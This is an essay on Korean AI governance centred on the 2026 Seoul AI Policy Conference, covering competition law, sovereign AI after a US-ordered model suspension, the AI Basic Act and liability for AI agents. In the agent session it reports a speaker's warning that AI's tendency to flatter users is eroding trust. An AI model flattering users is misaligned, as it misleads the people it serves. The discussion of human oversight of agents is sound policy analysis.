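A risk-based law sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do and puts the heaviest duties on the most dangerous ones before harm occurs. Competition authorities review mergers beforehand, but they more often act after a firm has abused its power. Applying the risk-based method to competition law would mean deciding early which AI markets need watching, perhaps because one firm controls data that its rivals cannot get. This is difficult because it is hard to tell how a new market will develop. An authority could end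 up protecting weak competitors if it steps in too soon, but customers may no longer be able to switch if it waits.

Korea has reason to take the question seriously. Sangchul Park puts NAVER's share of the domestic search market at 63% in 2025 and Google's at 30%, while Kakao has 97% of mobile messaging. Concentration also matters to his case against the AI Basic Act. He thinks employers and hospitals that buy AI can protect themselves by contract, because developers lack the power over customers that telephone companies have. That is reasonable while buyers can choose among many suppliers. If a few firms came to control the best models, a small hospital would have to accept their terms, and the ministry's decision to protect business users would look less misguided.

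## The Seoul AI Policy Conference

SAPI's main public event is the Seoul AI Policy Conference (SAIPCON), where Korean and foreign speakers discuss many of the subjects Lim writes about, including competition and the AI Basic Act. The 2026 meeting took place on 16 and 17 June at the Plaza Hotel in Seoul and was titled "Frontier Issues in AI Governance: Agents at the Gate". Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as sending emails or buying things, with little supervision.

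### Editions from 2017 to 2025

The conference probably goes back to SAPI's first year, but there is little evidence about the early editions. Robbins, who spoke at the 2026 meeting, writes in his essay *AI and the DMZ* that Lim and SAPI have hosted these conferences since 2017. The Center for Trustworthy AI says only, in its 2025 notice, that SAPI has brought experts together since 2017, which could include seminars. NAVER, which attended some early editions, later described the conference as annual.

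APRU, a network of Pacific Rim universities, listed one early meeting, a one-day conference on trust in AI at the Korea Press Center on 23 August. The listing, *AI Policy for the Future*, gives no year and names the host as "Seoul National University Initiative", which is almost certainly SAPI. Experts from universities, industry and government were to discuss accountability and fairness and develop "key recommendations" on the responsible use of AI. It is unclear whether they agreed on any.

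The conference was probably also held in August 2024. CTAI's list of press coverage includes several articles from 12 and 13 August that year about Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. According to the headlines, Kwon urged optimism about a technology still in its infancy and said that safety had to improve along with capability. In a headline from 14 August, Lim says that Korea should lead global AI governance. None of the headlines mentions the conference, so Kwon may have been in Seoul for something else. No other edition before 2025 has a documented date or theme.

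SAPI held the 2025 conference with CTAI on 21 August. According to its home page, CTAI does research on trustworthy AI that combines engineering with the humanities and social sciences. The two groups were already close, since Ko had been CTAI's first principal investigator and CTAI lists SAPI's smaller colloquia among its own events. One that July was about the European Union's risk-based AI law, and another was about generative AI and free speech.

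The theme in 2025 was coexistence in the age of AI, and the press notices advertised solutions to the social conflicts that AI causes. The Law Times, a Korean legal newspaper, headlined one article "AI in the Courtroom: Opportunity or Risk?", though the headline does not show which speakers held which view. The question was a practical one for Korean judges, because the judiciary had launched a committee in April to discuss using AI in trials. AI could help a court get through its files faster, but a judge might rely on an AI error that the losing side never sees and so cannot challenge. CTAI returned to the subject in 2026 with a seminar on the reliability of AI in judicial proceedings.

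### Who organises it and who comes

Lim organised the 2026 meeting with Eun-Ju Lee, a professor of communication at Seoul National University. Seoulz, a Korean news site, names Lee as CTAI's director. Ko co-hosted the meeting with Christopher Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania and founding director of its Center for Technology, Innovation and Competition.

Yoo's centre also organised at least one panel. Its academic director, Gus Hurwitz, put together the opening session, on AI in education and research. He invited Robbins, whom he had met the previous autumn when she spoke to graduate students at Penn. On the panel, Hurwitz focused on tacit knowledge, which he thinks people can pass on only through relationships. Robbins argued that the public's beliefs about AI come mostly from films and science fiction. NAVER had the same worry when it began work on its principles.

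Recruiting through partners gives a Korean law school access to many foreign speakers, but it probably tilts the programme towards American universities. Penn State Dickinson Law's *Associate Dean Daryl Lim speaks at Seoul AI Policy Conference* lists five people for the panel on open data and open models. Four work at American universities and the fifth at LG AI Research, part of the Korean electronics group. Daryl Lim, who is not Yong Lim, planned to argue that copyright disputes over AI start too late, with the trained model or its output. Many legally important decisions come earlier, when people collect, copy, keep and pass on the works in a dataset. He wants open data to come with a verifiable record of its origins.

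Penn State Dickinson Law says the conference brings together scholars, policymakers, industry leaders and civil society experts. Robbins describes a packed ballroom where attendees could follow every session in English or Korean. She says everyone told her it was the biggest conference yet, though neither source gives an attendance figure.

She writes as a grateful guest, but the basic facts in her account hold up. She counts 15 sessions, and her notes cover 12 of them if the talk on central banking is counted separately from the finance panel. The other three are the open data panel and two others reported in the Korean press, one on journalism and one on protecting minors.

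Her impression of a "marked absence of anxiety" fits the press coverage less well. One headline that CTAI collected reports a 1,325% rise in child sexual exploitation material. Another warns that a child who chatted with an AI assistant thousands of times was at risk of emotional manipulation, and that minors had no safeguards.

### Should Korea build its own AI?

Four days before the conference, the American company Anthropic announced that the US government had told it, on national security grounds, to block foreigners from its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no good way to block only foreign users, so it suspended both models for everyone. Korean companies and officials had long talked about "sovereign AI", roughly AI that a country controls itself, and the suspension gave them a concrete reason to want it.

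SAPI's guest on this subject was Gregory Allen, the American founder of the research group Decision Tree Research and a former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He argued his case most fully at a SAPI press briefing on 15 June, the day before the conference. In the ZDNet Korea report *[현장] "한국, AI 주권보다 대체불가 파트너 노려야"*, 이 (2026) quotes him as saying that Korea needs "guaranteed access", not AI sovereignty in itself.

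He argues that American companies spend so much on the best models that Korea would gain little by competing with them directly. He also finds the idea of sovereign AI confused. He has never heard an agreed definition, and governments that pursue it often end up buying more American chips and infrastructure, which the US government and American companies see as an opportunity.

Allen thinks Korea should instead make itself hard for the United States to do without. It has already done this in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and he thinks it could become a world leader in other areas, such as military and intelligence AI. He also credits American export controls with protecting Korea's chip makers. Without the controls, he says, the Chinese memory companies YMTC and CXMT would have become world-class and taken some of Korea's market.

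Allen did not think the Anthropic episode undermined any of this. He described it as a temporary limit on public access while American security officials checked the models' safeguards, and said that selective access for defending critical infrastructure continued. He pointed out that Korean companies and institutions belong to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cybersecurity partnership. But he thought the same thing could happen to models from Google or OpenAI.

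On 16 June Allen and Lim continued the discussion on stage. 김 (2026) reports in *[현장] "美 정부, 中 AI 자립 못 막아…성장 속도 늦추는 전략 내놔야"* that Allen said China's self-reliance in AI and chips was already a reality after more than ten years of state support, and that the United States could now only make it slower and more expensive. He criticised the Trump administration for restricting sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and then allowing some, saying such reversals strengthened China's belief that it should not depend on foreign technology. Other headlines from the session repeat his advice that Korea become an indispensable link in the supply chain. 김 reports no opinions from Lim, and Robbins, who attended, says she was listening too intently to take notes.

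Allen's account of China makes his advice to Korea less convincing. He thinks China has good reason to avoid relying on the United States, since American policy can change at any time. Korea is an ally, so the danger is smaller, but it had just lost access to two models overnight. Memory chips may not help much in a case like that. A company that has built its services on an American model is affected the same day it loses access, whereas a threat to withhold chips would take far longer to work and would hurt Korea's own exporters.

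Several Korean commentators drew the opposite lesson that summer, though none was replying to the session. Kim (2026), in *The Day the U.S. Turns Off the AI Switch*, wrote that even the closest ally can cut off access when its own interests require it. Im (2026), in *What are the minimum requirements for sovereign AI?*, conceded that the suspension was fairly short but still wanted Korea to control its own AI in core areas such as defence and finance. Choonsik Yoo (2026), in *Why South Korea's AI ambitions should extend beyond dominating chips*, reported that industry experts warn that leadership in hardware may not last. The experts want Korea to put domestic models and AI data centres first, because they expect more of the money to come from running AI services.

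Im's position seems the most sensible of these. A Korean model for defence or banking does not have to be the best in the world to keep essential services going during a cut-off. Building one would be much cheaper than the contest Allen warns against, and Korea could do it while still selling memory chips to everyone.

### Competition law and the AI Basic Act

The panel on competition and industrial policy included the competition law scholars Ariel Ezrachi, Friso Bostoen and John Newman. Newman asked whether competition regimes should move faster, and according to Robbins's notes, the answer was yes, because delay does harm. Competition cases often take years, and a ruling does little for a rival that has already closed. Agents could make this worse. If most people let one company's agent do their shopping, that company would decide which sellers they see, and it could favour its own products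 long before an investigation ended.

It is unclear whether by "faster" Newman meant quicker cases under existing law or rules set in advance, like the EU's Digital Markets Act, which puts standing duties on the largest online platforms. That law came up in a different session, which Christopher Yoo moderated. Quicker cases mainly need more staff and shorter procedures, while advance rules bring back the problem of predicting how a new market will develop.

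The same panel also led to a report in the Korean newspaper Industry Daily headlined "AI Basic Act Should Focus on Promotion, Not Regulation". CTAI lists the headline without naming the speaker. The same person could reasonably want both faster action against companies that abuse their power and fewer duties for companies that have done nothing wrong. But competition law protects customers and rivals, so it would not help a job applicant whom hiring software had rejected unfairly, which is the kind of harm the Basic Act is supposed to address.

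Other countries face the same choice. Tran Kien, a Vietnamese law professor, gave a presentation on whether Vietnam's 2025 AI law favours growth or reducing risk. Korea's law, which aims to do both, faces implementation problems, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

Choi Ki-young gave a good reply to the Industry Daily headline four months later at another event. He was science minister from 2019 to 2021, and in office when the government issued its growth-minded ethical standards. As 박 (2026) reports in *[아이포럼 2026] 최기영이 꺼낸 '콘택트'…AI 시대, 인류는 준비됐나*, Choi said that promotion and regulation are not opposites. He thought uncertain rules did more damage than regulation itself, and so did having no rules, which leaves companies guessing what the government will tolerate. On that view, cutting duties from the Act would help companies less than clarifying who has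 to do what.

### Who answers for an AI agent

Ko moderated the session on security and privacy when AI acts by itself. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, discussed the data that agents can access and the people who are supposed to supervise them. He called the supervisor a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, a person who nominally oversees an AI system can take the blame for something they had little power to prevent. He also warned that people hand over too much of their thinking to AI, and that its tendency to flatter users is causing a crisis of trust.

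Lawyers on the legal technology panel had much more confidence in supervision. They discussed a "human-in-command" design, in which an agent may draft an email but never send one to a client, an opponent or a court. Trevor Quick reported that nearly 69% of legal professionals now use generative AI, up from 31% in 2025.

The lawyers' rule is good for emails, but it does not answer Hartzog. A lawyer can properly read five drafts a day, but one who approves two hundred will start approving them without reading them properly, and the firm can still say that a human checked each one. Someone would have to limit how much one person approves, or make the company that sells the agent share the liability.

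Health care may reach this point sooner. Julia Adler-Milstein, who studies health information systems, asked how much of a medical task AI should take on, including whether it should act without anyone approving each step. She gave the example of Utah, where an AI now renews some prescriptions by itself. Paige Nong said that patients want to know when AI is used in their treatment but that hospitals generally don't tell them. Patients who don't know AI was used are in a poor position to complain about a mistake, whoever is legally responsible for it.

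### The conference and Korean policy

Few Korean officials are identifiable among the 2026 speakers. One headline from the finance session quotes "Bank of Korea's Lee" on the economic shock from the US-Iran war, not on AI. This is probably Soohyung Lee, whom Robbins lists on that panel. Fernando Perez-Cruz came from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Ko had chaired the privacy regulator until the previous autumn but took part as a professor. No minister or member of the National Assembly appears in these accounts, though other officials may well have been in the audience.

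None of the accounts of the 2025 or 2026 meeting mentions a joint statement or recommendations. At the end of the 2026 meeting, organisers and participants said that AI governance would have to work across sectors, institutions and borders. Few would dispute this, but it is not a specific measure that a ministry could adopt.

*President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that on 24 July, five weeks after Allen's visit, President Lee Jae Myung promised at a summit in San Francisco to make Korea a core part of an "irreplaceable" AI supply chain. This is the nearest thing to a policy result, and the wording is close to Allen's, but nothing connects the speech to the conference, and the similarity is probably a coincidence. Korea was already a leading maker of AI memory, and a president promoting the country to technology executives had little need for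 an American analyst to suggest the idea.

The conference's clearest effect is on the press. CTAI lists 12 Korean articles on the 2026 meeting, three of them about Allen. The briefing the day before also gave reporters time with him while the Anthropic story was still recent. Press coverage can influence policy because officials read newspapers, but it favours well-known, quotable guests over careful panels on who is liable for an AI agent.

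The Korean groups that fought over the Basic Act, such as Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, do not appear among the named speakers. Some civic groups may have spoken at the session on minors, whose speakers are not named in the headlines. The job applicants, patients and elderly users whom these systems affect seem to have been present mainly as subjects of discussion. No named speaker came from China, although Robbins writes that its AI strategy "loomed over every discussion". Someone from the civic groups would have been the most useful addition to a debate on whether the Basic Act should promote or regulate, because they could have answered the case for promotion.
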